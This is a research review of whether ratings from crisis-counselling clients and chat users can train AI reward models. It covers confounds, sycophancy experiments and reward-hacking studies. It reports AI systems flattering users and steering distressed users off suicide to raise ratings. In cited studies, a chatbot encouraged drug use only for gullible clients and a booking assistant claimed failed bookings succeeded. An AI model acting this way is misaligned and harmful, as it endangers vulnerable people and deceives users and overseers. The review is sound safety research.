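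Counsellors fill in the ladder from what they learned in the chat, so a counsellor who never asks about suicide may record no risk where there was some. Recorded difficulty is therefore partly a result of the behaviour under study. If counsellors in the invented service recognise a hard chat only when they ask about safety, the records would show 600 hard chats, all with the question, and 1,400 easy ones, 400 of which were actually hard. Among the chats recorded as easy, 95% get a good rating when the counsellor asked and 83.8% when they didn't. An analyst who controls for difficulty with these records would conclude that asking adds 11 points. The true effect is 5 points, and the uncorrected estimate was −6.

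Difficulty also complicates comparisons between services. In a similar survey of the Lifeline Crisis Chat, another American service, 66.8% of clients considered the chat helpful, against 86.5% at Crisis Text Line. Almost 84% of the Lifeline clients were suicidal, compared with 23% at Crisis Text Line, and Gould and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the less positive answers. But even if the lowest suicide-risk odds ratio in their own results, 0.74, applied to every Crisis Text Line client, the share who found the chat helpful would fall only to about 83%. Most of the 20-point gap must therefore come from something else, possibly other differences between the clients, differences in who answered the survey, or a difference in the help itself.

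### Length as a cause and a result of satisfaction

Clients who like a chat tend to stay in it, so length is often a consequence of satisfaction. Length can also be a mediator, a factor through which a counsellor's behaviour has its effect. For example, a good question may get the client to say more, and saying more may be what helps. The link between length and satisfaction can also be confounded, since a client with a free evening may chat for longer and be in a better mood.

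There is some evidence that longer conversations help clients as well as reflecting their satisfaction. On 7 Cups, Yang and colleagues found that clients whose conversations had more turns were very slightly less depressed afterward (a coefficient of −0.023 on the PHQ-2), though not less anxious on average. The association was stronger for clients who started with worse symptoms, and for them it appeared in both depression and anxiety. The result is only a correlation, but a symptom questionnaire completed on another day is less likely than a star rating to reflect momentary enjoyment of the conversation.

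Comparing only chats of the same length, the obvious remedy, can create a new error if length is a consequence of satisfaction. Suppose half of a service's counsellors are warm and half are cool, half of its clients are patient, and clients and counsellors are matched at random. Impatient clients leave cool counsellors within minutes, and everyone else stays for a long chat. Impatient clients with cool counsellors give good ratings 70% of the time. That rate rises by 10 percentage points if the client is patient and by 5 if the counsellor is warm. Among long chats, however, warm and cool counsellors both get good ratings 80% of the time, because the cool counsellors' long chats are all with patient clients.

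In the long chats, the cool counsellors have only patient clients left, who give them good ratings 80% of the time. The warm counsellors still have both kinds of client, who give them good ratings 85% and 75% of the time, for an average of 80%. Warmth adds five percentage points with every client, but the averages are equal because the cool counsellors have already driven away the clients who rate most harshly.

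Researchers who leave out short chats also leave out clients who quit early. Gould and colleagues had surveys only from conversations of at least 10 messages, and Wang and colleagues required at least 20. If some of the excluded clients left because of how the counsellor opened the chat, both studies will underrate good openings.

If length is left uncorrected, a reward model trained on session ratings would learn to score long conversations highly, and an assistant trained on that model would learn to prolong them. If people stay because they are satisfied, prolonging the conversation by other means, such as ending every reply with another question, would raise the reward model's score without making them any more satisfied. The length of individual replies raises a related problem, which experiments on AI reward models have studied more directly.

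### Rapport as part of the help

Of everything Gould and colleagues measured, rapport was the most closely linked to whether clients found the conversation helpful. Among clients who strongly agreed that the counsellor was genuinely concerned about them, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. The odds of finding it helpful were almost 24 times as high for clients who agreed at all as for those who disagreed or gave a neutral answer.

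An effect that large is hard to believe. Clients answered both questions in the same survey, so a good mood or a trusting nature could have raised both answers. But some of the link is probably real, because feeling cared for can be much of what a lonely or frightened person wants. Psychotherapy research also suggests that alliance makes a small but real contribution to recovery.

To the extent that rapport is a mediator, adjusting for it removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Suppose reflecting a client's feelings raises the share of good ratings by six points, four of them because the client feels understood. Comparing only clients who felt equally understood would show a gain of two points. That is the effect of reflection apart from making clients feel understood, which few counsellors would want to know.

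The Crisis Text Line results are adjusted in the same way. Gould and colleagues entered all their variables together, so their odds ratio of 0.70 for depression compares depressed and non-depressed clients who gave the same answer about the counsellor's concern. But depressed clients were also less likely to feel that the counsellor was concerned (odds ratio 0.78). If depression lowers ratings partly by making people feel less cared for, 0.70 leaves out that part and the full link is stronger. Clients who intended to act within 24 hours were more likely to feel genuine concern than clients with no recorded risk (odds ratio 1.37), perhaps because counsellors worked harder for them. Their odds of finding the chat helpful were somewhat lower once the model held that feeling constant, so the two differences could largely cancel out.

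The behaviours that make counsellors seem concerned are easier to imitate than concern itself. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* describes using several machine-learning models to analyse more than 57,000 chats. Clients were more likely to feel genuine concern when the counsellor matched them in message length, formality, speed and emotional intensity. Positive language was also associated with more perceived concern, especially when it varied. Frequent use of "I" and "me" and heavy use of the platform's prewritten templates were associated with less.

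These findings are correlations, and the one on positive language needs particular caution given what Zhang and colleagues found about positive tone. The finding on matching is more credible because it resembles their result on echoing, which held after their corrections. The advice on "I" and "me" may not apply to other platforms, since Wang and colleagues found that 7 Cups listeners who disclosed more about themselves got higher ratings.

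Matching a client's style takes attention, so it may be a fair sign that a volunteer is listening. An AI model can match style in every reply without understanding the problem, and a reward model trained on ratings would reward the match whether or not the AI understood. Removing everything that correlates with rapport is risky because it would also penalise replies that comfort people by understanding them. Separating style matching from understanding requires a measure other than the rating, such as whether the person's symptoms improved or whether the reply got the problem right.

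### What cancels when a rater compares two replies

Pairwise comparisons remove some of these distortions automatically. Suppose that a rater's opinion of a reply is the sum of several parts:

score = usefulness of the reply + appeal of its length + appeal of its warmth + difficulty of the prompt + leniency of the rater.

All five parts affect the rating a client gives a session. In a pairwise comparison, difficulty and leniency are the same for both replies, so they cancel out in the Bradley-Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the amount that cancels can differ between prompts.

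A useful but curt reply might earn 0.8 points for usefulness and 0.1 for warmth, while a less useful but kinder one earns 0.5 and 0.6. The totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so the rater prefers the kinder reply with a probability of sigmoid(0.2), or 55%. If the client's problem is so grim that any reply loses two points, the totals become −1.1 and −0.9, and the probability is still 55% because both replies lose the same amount. Warmth does affect the preference, because the replies differ in it. On usefulness alone, the rater would have preferred the curt reply 57% of the time.

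| What influences the rater | Effect on a session rating | Effect on a pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the client's problem | Remains | Cancels |
| Rater's leniency or mood | Remains | Cancels |
| Length of the reply | Remains | Remains |
| Warmth of the reply | Remains | Remains |
| Warmth counting for more when the problem is hard | Remains | Remains |
| One rater's particular liking for long replies | Remains | Remains |

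The last two rows show the limits of the argument, because only influences that add the same amount to both replies cancel. If raters value warmth twice as much when the client is in despair, difficulty still affects the comparison by changing how much warmth counts. Similarly, a rater's leniency cancels because it raises both scores equally, but a preference for long replies favours the longer one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of such rater effects as an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that real data often violate the model's assumptions.

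Within those limits, comparisons would solve the problem of the safety question, because the rater would see two replies to the same client, one that asks about suicide and one that doesn't. The client's situation couldn't then count against only the reply that asks. If the rater values what the client values, the five-point benefit would show up as a preference for asking.

The drawback of this cancellation is that comparisons never show how good a reply is in absolute terms. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, a reward model's scores approach the true ones, but only up to an added constant. So a score of 3 for a reply about a missed bus and 1 for a reply about a bereavement doesn't mean that the first user got better help. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises developers to judge such a model by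 how well it predicts new comparisons and how it affects the assistant's behaviour, and not to treat its raw scores as absolute measures of value.

### When the assistant can change the subject

An assistant that writes a single reply can't choose the prompt. If the reward model lowers the score of every possible reply to a prompt about suicide by the same amount, the best reply still scores highest. Difficulty can mislead the reward model while it learns from session ratings, as in the invented service, but once the model has learned the right value for each behaviour, difficulty no longer affects single replies.

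A conversation is different, because what the assistant writes now affects what the client writes next. If training rewards the whole conversation, the total is

reward for the conversation = sum over all turns of (quality of the reply + ease of the client's message).

The assistant has no control over how easy the client's first message is, but its first reply partly determines how easy every later message is. It can therefore raise its total rating by steering the client toward easier subjects, without giving better replies.

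In the invented service, a hard chat earns a good rating 70% of the time without a question about safety and 75% of the time with one. An easy chat without the question earns a good rating 90% of the time. Suppose a client writes that work has been awful and that some nights they don't see the point of going on. If the assistant asks what they mean, it has a 75% chance of a good rating. If it sympathises about work and asks about weekend plans, and the client goes along, the chance is closer to 90%. The reward model in this example scores the safety question correctly, but asking it raises the chance of a good rating by only 5 percentage points, while changing the subject can raise it by up to 20.

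This is an inference, and it assumes that clients will rate a session the same way whether the assistant moved them to an easy subject or they started with one. Some won't, and a client who notices that the assistant ignored what they said may give it the lowest rating of all. The incentive to change the subject is strongest with clients who partly want to avoid the difficult one, and they are also the least likely to complain.

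Pairwise comparisons of single replies don't remove the incentive to steer conversations toward cheerful subjects. They determine how replies to the same prompt score relative to each other, but not the constant added to all of those scores. This is harmless as long as training never compares scores across prompts, but adding up the scores over a conversation does compare them. If the reward model happens to give higher scores to replies in cheerful conversations, the assistant will learn to make conversations cheerful, even though no rater expressed that preference. Having raters compare whole conversations wouldn't cancel out the effect of the subject either, because two conversations that begin with the same message can end up on very different subjects.

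An assistant can also change its average rating by changing who keeps using it. If the invented service's counsellors never ask about safety, 80% of its 2,000 chats get a good rating. If half of the clients with hard problems then stopped using it, the share would rise to 83.3% across the remaining 1,000 easy and 500 hard chats, even though the clients who stayed got no better help and 500 people no longer got any.

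## Experiments on what people reward in an assistant's replies

Perez, Ringer and colleagues showed in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that AI models often agree with opinions that users state. One possible cause is that companies train models on human comparisons of replies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of paid workers who had chatted with an AI model and picked the better of two replies. The workers tended to favour replies that agreed with the user's stated views, even when those replies were no more truthful. The paper also introduced a test in which a model comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics after the user says they really like or dislike it. Newer models still do badly on this test. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain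 (2026) ran it on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared the comments with those the model wrote when the user gave no opinion. Leaving out ties, the comments were more positive 94.7% of the time when the user said they liked the work and 2.2% when the user said they disliked it.

The length of a reply can also affect how highly a reward model scores it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that when language models were trained against reward models, most of the rise in reward came from longer replies. A reward that measured only length produced most of the same improvement in judged quality. Later ratings by people fit this pattern but don't prove it. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots' answers were longer and better rated than therapists'. By its figures, a random ChatGPT answer is longer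 than a random therapist's answer about 98% of the time, compared with about 83% for Google's Gemini. Raters who had never had therapy also rated Gemini lower than ChatGPT. But raters with less than a year of therapy did not, and the chatbots' answers were also more positive in tone, so the ratings can't show how much length mattered by itself.

### Flattery about people's own disputes

Assistants often take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

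The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, so they stood in for the person being helped. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns, so the person judging the replies was the person being helped, as on 7 Cups.

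The table shows how much the endorsing reply changed each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
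| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Every effect was smaller for real disputes than for imagined ones, probably because people already have firm views about their own disputes. Even so, the endorsing assistant got higher ratings while making people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair", so asking them whether it was fair wouldn't have revealed the problem.

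Participants said how willing they were to repair the relationship, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. The closest evidence of behaviour is the letters participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. The real disputes also had no Reddit verdict, so some participants who became more confident that they were right may have been right.

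In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Participants responded mostly to whether the reply took their side. Tone did not significantly affect the quality ratings or participants' views of the dispute. Its only clear effect was that endorsement raised trust in the assistant's integrity less when the tone was warm.

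In the second experiment, an AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. This belief raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 points for endorsement, but had no significant effect on how much the replies persuaded participants. People can therefore rate a reply lower because it came from an AI and still be persuaded by it.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare endorsement with disapproval, so the results don't show whether endorsement raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. Clients on a peer counselling platform also seldom have to choose between a volunteer who says they did nothing wrong and one who scolds them.

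### Flattering and neutral assistants

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant. Ordinary models tend to agree, so they used a second AI step to remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. In all their live-chat studies, the person who had asked for advice did the judging.

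In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral assistant, then rated the support they received. The ratings differed most for esteem support, which means recognition of a person's strengths. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would rate esteem support higher than a random person from the neutral group about 70% of the time. The figure is about 65% for emotional support and about 52% for practical advice, where the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

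Another 500 people had short chats with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order and without labels, and chose one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This resembles the pairwise comparisons used to train most reward models, except that the people choosing had a personal stake in the conversation. Those who chose the flattering assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

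The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with one assistant, and the rest had none. Many topics involved doubtful plans, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where the assistant's agreement could do some harm. People with the flattering assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one. They also felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing from earlier chats.

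The flattering group felt no more understood by other people than the neutral group did, and showed no more intellectual humility. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with others. That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. But a developer who looked only at the ratings after each chat would have judged the flattering assistant better and missed the lower social satisfaction.

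In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether flattery makes people harsher about those they are in conflict with. One conversation with the flattering assistant did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking more than a conversation with the neutral assistant did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from critical replies making people reconsider. This is only a possible explanation, because the two teams asked different questions about the disputes.

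### More flattery than people are used to

Two experiments made an ordinary assistant more flattering than usual, and neither found that people liked it better.

Naveed and Fain wrote instructions that turned GPT-5.4-mini into an accuracy-first assistant, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, and kept an ordinary version for comparison. They tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

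The team then had 200 people each use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Participants rated their own conversations, but they hadn't come with a problem. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one.

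Participants never saw the factual test, so they didn't knowingly reward wrong answers. The instructions for the accuracy-first assistant changed its manner as well as its opinions, so the way it disagreed may also have lowered its ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, including the one people rated worst in the discussions.

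In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger test. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with a more sycophantic one or went straight to the decision. In the ordinary chats, 62% of the considerations the assistant raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic chats.

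Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, but the roughly 10,000 ratings are enough to rule out a sizeable preference for more sycophancy. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness than the older GPT-4o.

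The same experiment also shows that a moderately flattering assistant can help. On tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted with the ordinary assistant made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had no chat. Across all tasks, it moved people away from their initial leaning. Only 10% of 249 surveyed experts had expected it to move them that far. The more sycophantic version produced much less of this shift. It also seems to have reduced errors by less and made people more certain of their answers.

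Smaller experiments suggest that people don't always recognise flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They felt more engaged with the less sycophantic one and thought they had improved more with it, but they seem to have largely missed the difference between the two. One participant noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

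These findings are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's ordinary assistants and then levels off. The critical replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the neutral ones in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were both less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. The flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. By contrast, Naveed and Fain, like Conlon and Schwardmann, started from an ordinary assistant and made it more agreeable. The setting probably matters too, because someone describing a painful quarrel doesn't want the same things as someone deciding how to invest.

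A reward model could learn that people prefer more agreeable replies without learning the point at which this stops being true. If its training data mostly compare critical replies with agreeable ones, they will contain few examples of replies that agree too much.

Averages also don't show how users differ. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought affirmation and valued it as emotional support. Others lost trust in the assistant, and a few tested it by proposing ideas they knew were bad. One user with anxiety complained that it supplied illness statistics on request, which made their anxious spiral worse. The researchers found these posts by searching for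 words related to flattery, so they can't say how common each view is among users in general.

### Lay raters and clinicians

The available studies suggest that professionals often prefer the same replies as users do, so a developer who worries that users reward flattery may not avoid the problem by asking professionals to rate the replies instead.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a website where licensed therapists publicly answer questions about mental health. They collected answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI had written some of them. None of the raters had asked the questions themselves.

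The public rated the chatbots' answers higher for clarity, relevance, encouragement, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also tended to rate them higher on all five, and found them more acceptable from a professional perspective. Many of the therapists' results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, partly because the sample of therapists was so small.

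*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports a similar result for newspaper advice columns. The judges were 43 licensed clinicians, again outsiders who didn't know who had written each piece of advice. On five-point scales, the AI advice averaged 3.45 for emotional empathy and the experts' advice 3.05. For scientific quality, the AI advice averaged 3.46 and the experts' 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance.

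The content of the replies may be one reason for the higher ratings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants rated replies to patients' questions on a public forum, and they too preferred the chatbot's replies to the physicians'. The chatbot's replies included more validation and more praise for seeking help, and gave fewer orders. Participants also saw more empathy in any reply they believed a physician had written, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher marks to replies they thought were from a person.

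These results don't prove that flattery sways clinicians, because the chatbots' answers may have been better, especially if therapists wrote quickly when answering strangers on a website. But these clinicians' ratings mostly agreed with the public's, so they wouldn't have corrected for whatever the public liked.

People can also rate a reply highly without trusting its source. About three-quarters of the members of the public in Wang, Keedy and colleagues' study would still rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in therapy.

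Professionals also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated 360 AI replies about conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. Their average scores for empathy and validation were 4.19, 3.65 and 2.94. Across all the qualities they rated, the most generous expert gave a higher score than the strictest one 52% of the time and a lower score 15% of the time. A reward model trained on one expert's ratings would learn a noticeably different standard from a model trained on another's.

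None of these studies had the person who asked for help and a clinician rate the same reply, which is the comparison that matters most for this subject. Both kinds of outside rater may agree because the advice doesn't affect them.

### Reward models and the Starling result

People's liking for flattery affects an assistant only if the reward model learns it, and not every reward model does. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied the poem test to two publicly available reward models. They had a language model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the comment with the highest reward. They then calculated

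gap = share of comments that became more positive when the user liked the poem − share that became more positive when the user disliked it.

The baseline in each case is a comment written when the user gave no opinion. The gap is about 0 for an even-handed model and 100 percentage points for a completely sycophantic one.

When the reward model UltraRM was used, the gap widened as the number of candidate comments grew, so picking high-reward comments meant picking flattering ones. The gap narrowed with another reward model, Starling-RM. Full training against Starling-RM had little effect, since the resulting assistant, Starling-LM, had a gap of about 63 points and the model it was trained from was already almost as sycophantic.

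UltraRM's training data included human preferences, while an AI model made all the judgements in Starling-RM's. This difference doesn't establish that human raters supply the bias towards flattery, because the AI model was itself sycophantic, as Papadatos and Freedman point out. Starling-RM is also about half the size of UltraRM and may not have been capable enough to learn a preference for flattery. The result shows that training on comparisons doesn't have to increase flattery, but not which of these differences is responsible.

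### Counterparts in peer counselling

Client ratings are most comparable to experiments in which people discussed their own problems and then judged the assistant, such as Cheng and colleagues' third experiment and the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Affirmation by assistants has a clear counterpart on 7 Cups, where praise had one of the stronger links with ratings (an odds ratio of 1.037 per message). But in motivational interviewing, an affirmation recognises a client's effort or strength, whereas the flattering assistants endorsed what the user had done. A volunteer can praise a client for facing up to a quarrel without agreeing that the other person caused it. None of the 17 codes that Shah and colleagues used marks a message that takes the client's side, so the 7 Cups analysis can't show whether clients reward that too. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue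 that training on momentary approval leads AI models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. If users reward both, their ratings would not prevent this.

The evidence on warmth from AI assistants and peer counselling agrees most closely when warmth means feeling understood. Feeling understood was the main reason people gave for choosing the flattering assistant, and at Crisis Text Line the sense that a counsellor was genuinely concerned was the strongest correlate of finding a chat helpful. Warm wording alone seems to matter less. It had little effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and sympathetic messages had no clear link with ratings on 7 Cups.

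When comparing length, an assistant's reply is most like a single message from a volunteer. Crisis Text Line counsellors who wrote longer messages got better ratings, even after Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences between shifts. Neither the counselling studies nor the comparisons of chatbots with therapists varied length while keeping the content the same.

Agreement about facts has a weaker counterpart in peer counselling, because clients seldom ask a volunteer to confirm something that can be looked up. They are more likely to say that a friend's silence means contempt, which the volunteer can't verify. The nearest evidence is Li and colleagues' study of challenges on Xinling, but it didn't directly link those challenges to clients' scores, so it can't show whether counsellors get lower scores for disagreeing.

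## What models learn when trained to raise user ratings

The experiments on raters show which replies people prefer, but not how an assistant changes when training rewards it thousands of times for giving those replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a therapy chatbot this way. It learned to encourage drug use, gambling and theft, but only with clients who would rate it well for doing so.

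### A therapy chatbot and its simulated clients

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote profiles for tens of thousands of simulated clients, each with a history, character traits and an opening message about one of 12 problems, such as drinking, overspending or violence. A separate copy of Llama rated the chatbot's reply as the client would, on a scale of 1 to 10. Like a star rating on 7 Cups, this is an absolute score from the person seeking help, but it covers one reply instead of a whole session.

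The team didn't simply take the number that the rating model wrote. They used the probability that the model gave to each possible number:

rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

A model torn equally between 8 and 9 therefore gives 8.5. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a new batch of clients.
2. The rating model scores every reply.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training ignores the rest.
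4. A method called KTO, which can learn from good and bad examples that don't come in pairs, makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The updated chatbot then replies to the next batch, and the rounds continue until the ratings stop rising. Each round trains the chatbot on its own latest replies, so when a slightly more agreeable reply scores well, the next round starts from it.

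Some clients wanted the chatbot to approve of a harmful choice and rated it highly when it did. Williams and colleagues call these users "gameable", and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other clients, whose profiles described them as independent, gave the same encouragement low ratings.

When every client was susceptible, the chatbot went from giving almost entirely appropriate replies to encouraging harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When susceptible and non-susceptible clients were mixed, it learned to treat them differently. In one comparison, a man three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. If his profile describes him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot urges him to take the drug. If the profile describes him as open to other ways of handling stress, the chatbot reminds him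 what he has lost to addiction and suggests looking for alternatives.

The team also trained assistants for three other tasks, including booking tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave low ratings when they were told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which users couldn't check. Callers' ratings of crisis lines have the same weakness, because callers may not notice when a counsellor forgets to ask about suicide.

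### When only 2% of clients are susceptible

The chatbot still learned to target susceptible clients when they made up only 2% of the total, while it behaved well with nearly everyone else. Suppose a service has 1,000 clients, 20 of them susceptible. The susceptible clients rate a reply that approves of a harmful choice 9 and a careful reply 4, while the others rate them 2 and 8. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it gets the highest average rating by approving of harmful choices for the 20 and giving careful replies to the other 980.

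| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Approves of everyone's harmful choice | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone a careful reply | 7.92 |
| Approves only for the 20 susceptible clients | 8.02 |

Training for the highest average rating favours the last policy. Its average is only a tenth of a point higher than that of careful replies, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change. The 20 susceptible clients can also have a large influence on training. If the top sixteenth of these chats, about 62, count as thumbs-up, those clients could supply almost a third of them.

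The chatbot doesn't need to be certain that a client is susceptible. With these ratings, approval pays if

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the client is susceptible. This holds when p is above about 55%, so any clue that raises p past that point will do.

Williams and colleagues tested how obvious the clue to a client's susceptibility had to be. In one version, the profiles differed only in the client's favourite colour, red for susceptible clients and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, the opening messages were the same for both groups, and the chatbot had to distinguish them by how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible clients and, by mistake, with 20% of the others. Half the clients in these follow-up tests were susceptible,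 so such mistakes might be rarer where few clients are susceptible.

### Whether standard tests noticed

Existing tests mostly didn't detect the behaviour. The team ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy, including the one with poems and arguments that Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced, and a test of toxic language. Scores often stayed about the same even when all the clients in training had been susceptible. With 2% susceptible, the therapy chatbot's scores were no different from those of the original model. The tests contain few prompts that resemble a susceptible client asking for permission, so they seldom trigger the behaviour.

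Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made harmful behavior harder to detect. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, but they improved the test scores. Using another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant trained this way talked users out of booking at all, which is harder to spot than a lie.

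AI judges recognised the most blatant therapy replies when they read conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer has. They often missed gentler manipulation. The private reasoning that the team had the chatbot write before answering didn't help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the client. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it isn't good evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

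### What simulated ratings leave uncertain

The biggest limitation is that an AI model played every client and gave every rating. Nobody knows what share of real clients would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, or whether they would keep doing so after suffering the consequences. Parts of the set-up were also unrealistic, such as the booking tool that failed every time. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulation can't show how often chatbots would learn this behaviour in practice. They argue that such ratings from a small minority of real users would be enough to produce it, which is plausible.

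The result doesn't seem to be limited to one model, since the team found similar behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, although even the largest was small by today's standards. They did not find more harm in conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable in those conversations.

Later studies support the general pattern, though not every detail. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often two Llama models made positive claims when the truth was unknown or negative, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that deception and disinformation increased along with sales, votes and engagement. In neither study does a false claim show that the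 model knew it was false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) therefore separates deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up without any sign that it knows better.

The best evidence from real people suggests a milder effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ratings that 1,500 people had given to AI replies in their own conversations. They trained one version of Llama on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people chatted with both versions, an ordinary Llama, and a Llama that had only been given a description of them. The participants did not know which was which. Emotional wellbeing was one of the four topics.

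People preferred the two versions trained on ratings. Those versions were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They were wordier too, even though the ratings were for replies from models told to stay under 50 words. People preferred the version adapted to each person surprisingly little more than the pooled version.

That last result is compatible with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because the two kinds of training differ. Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, most of them for replies by other models, so their assistant could not try a new tactic, be rewarded for it and develop it further. Their results show that real ratings can teach flattery, but not whether repeated rounds of training with real users would lead to anything worse. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with human judges by Wen and colleagues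 (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about factual questions and code. Those judges were less involved in the conversation than a client is, so the model had fewer personal details to exploit.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta has tested this kind of training on a live product. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to three versions of the assistant, which were trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the reward model that predicts hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

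| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |

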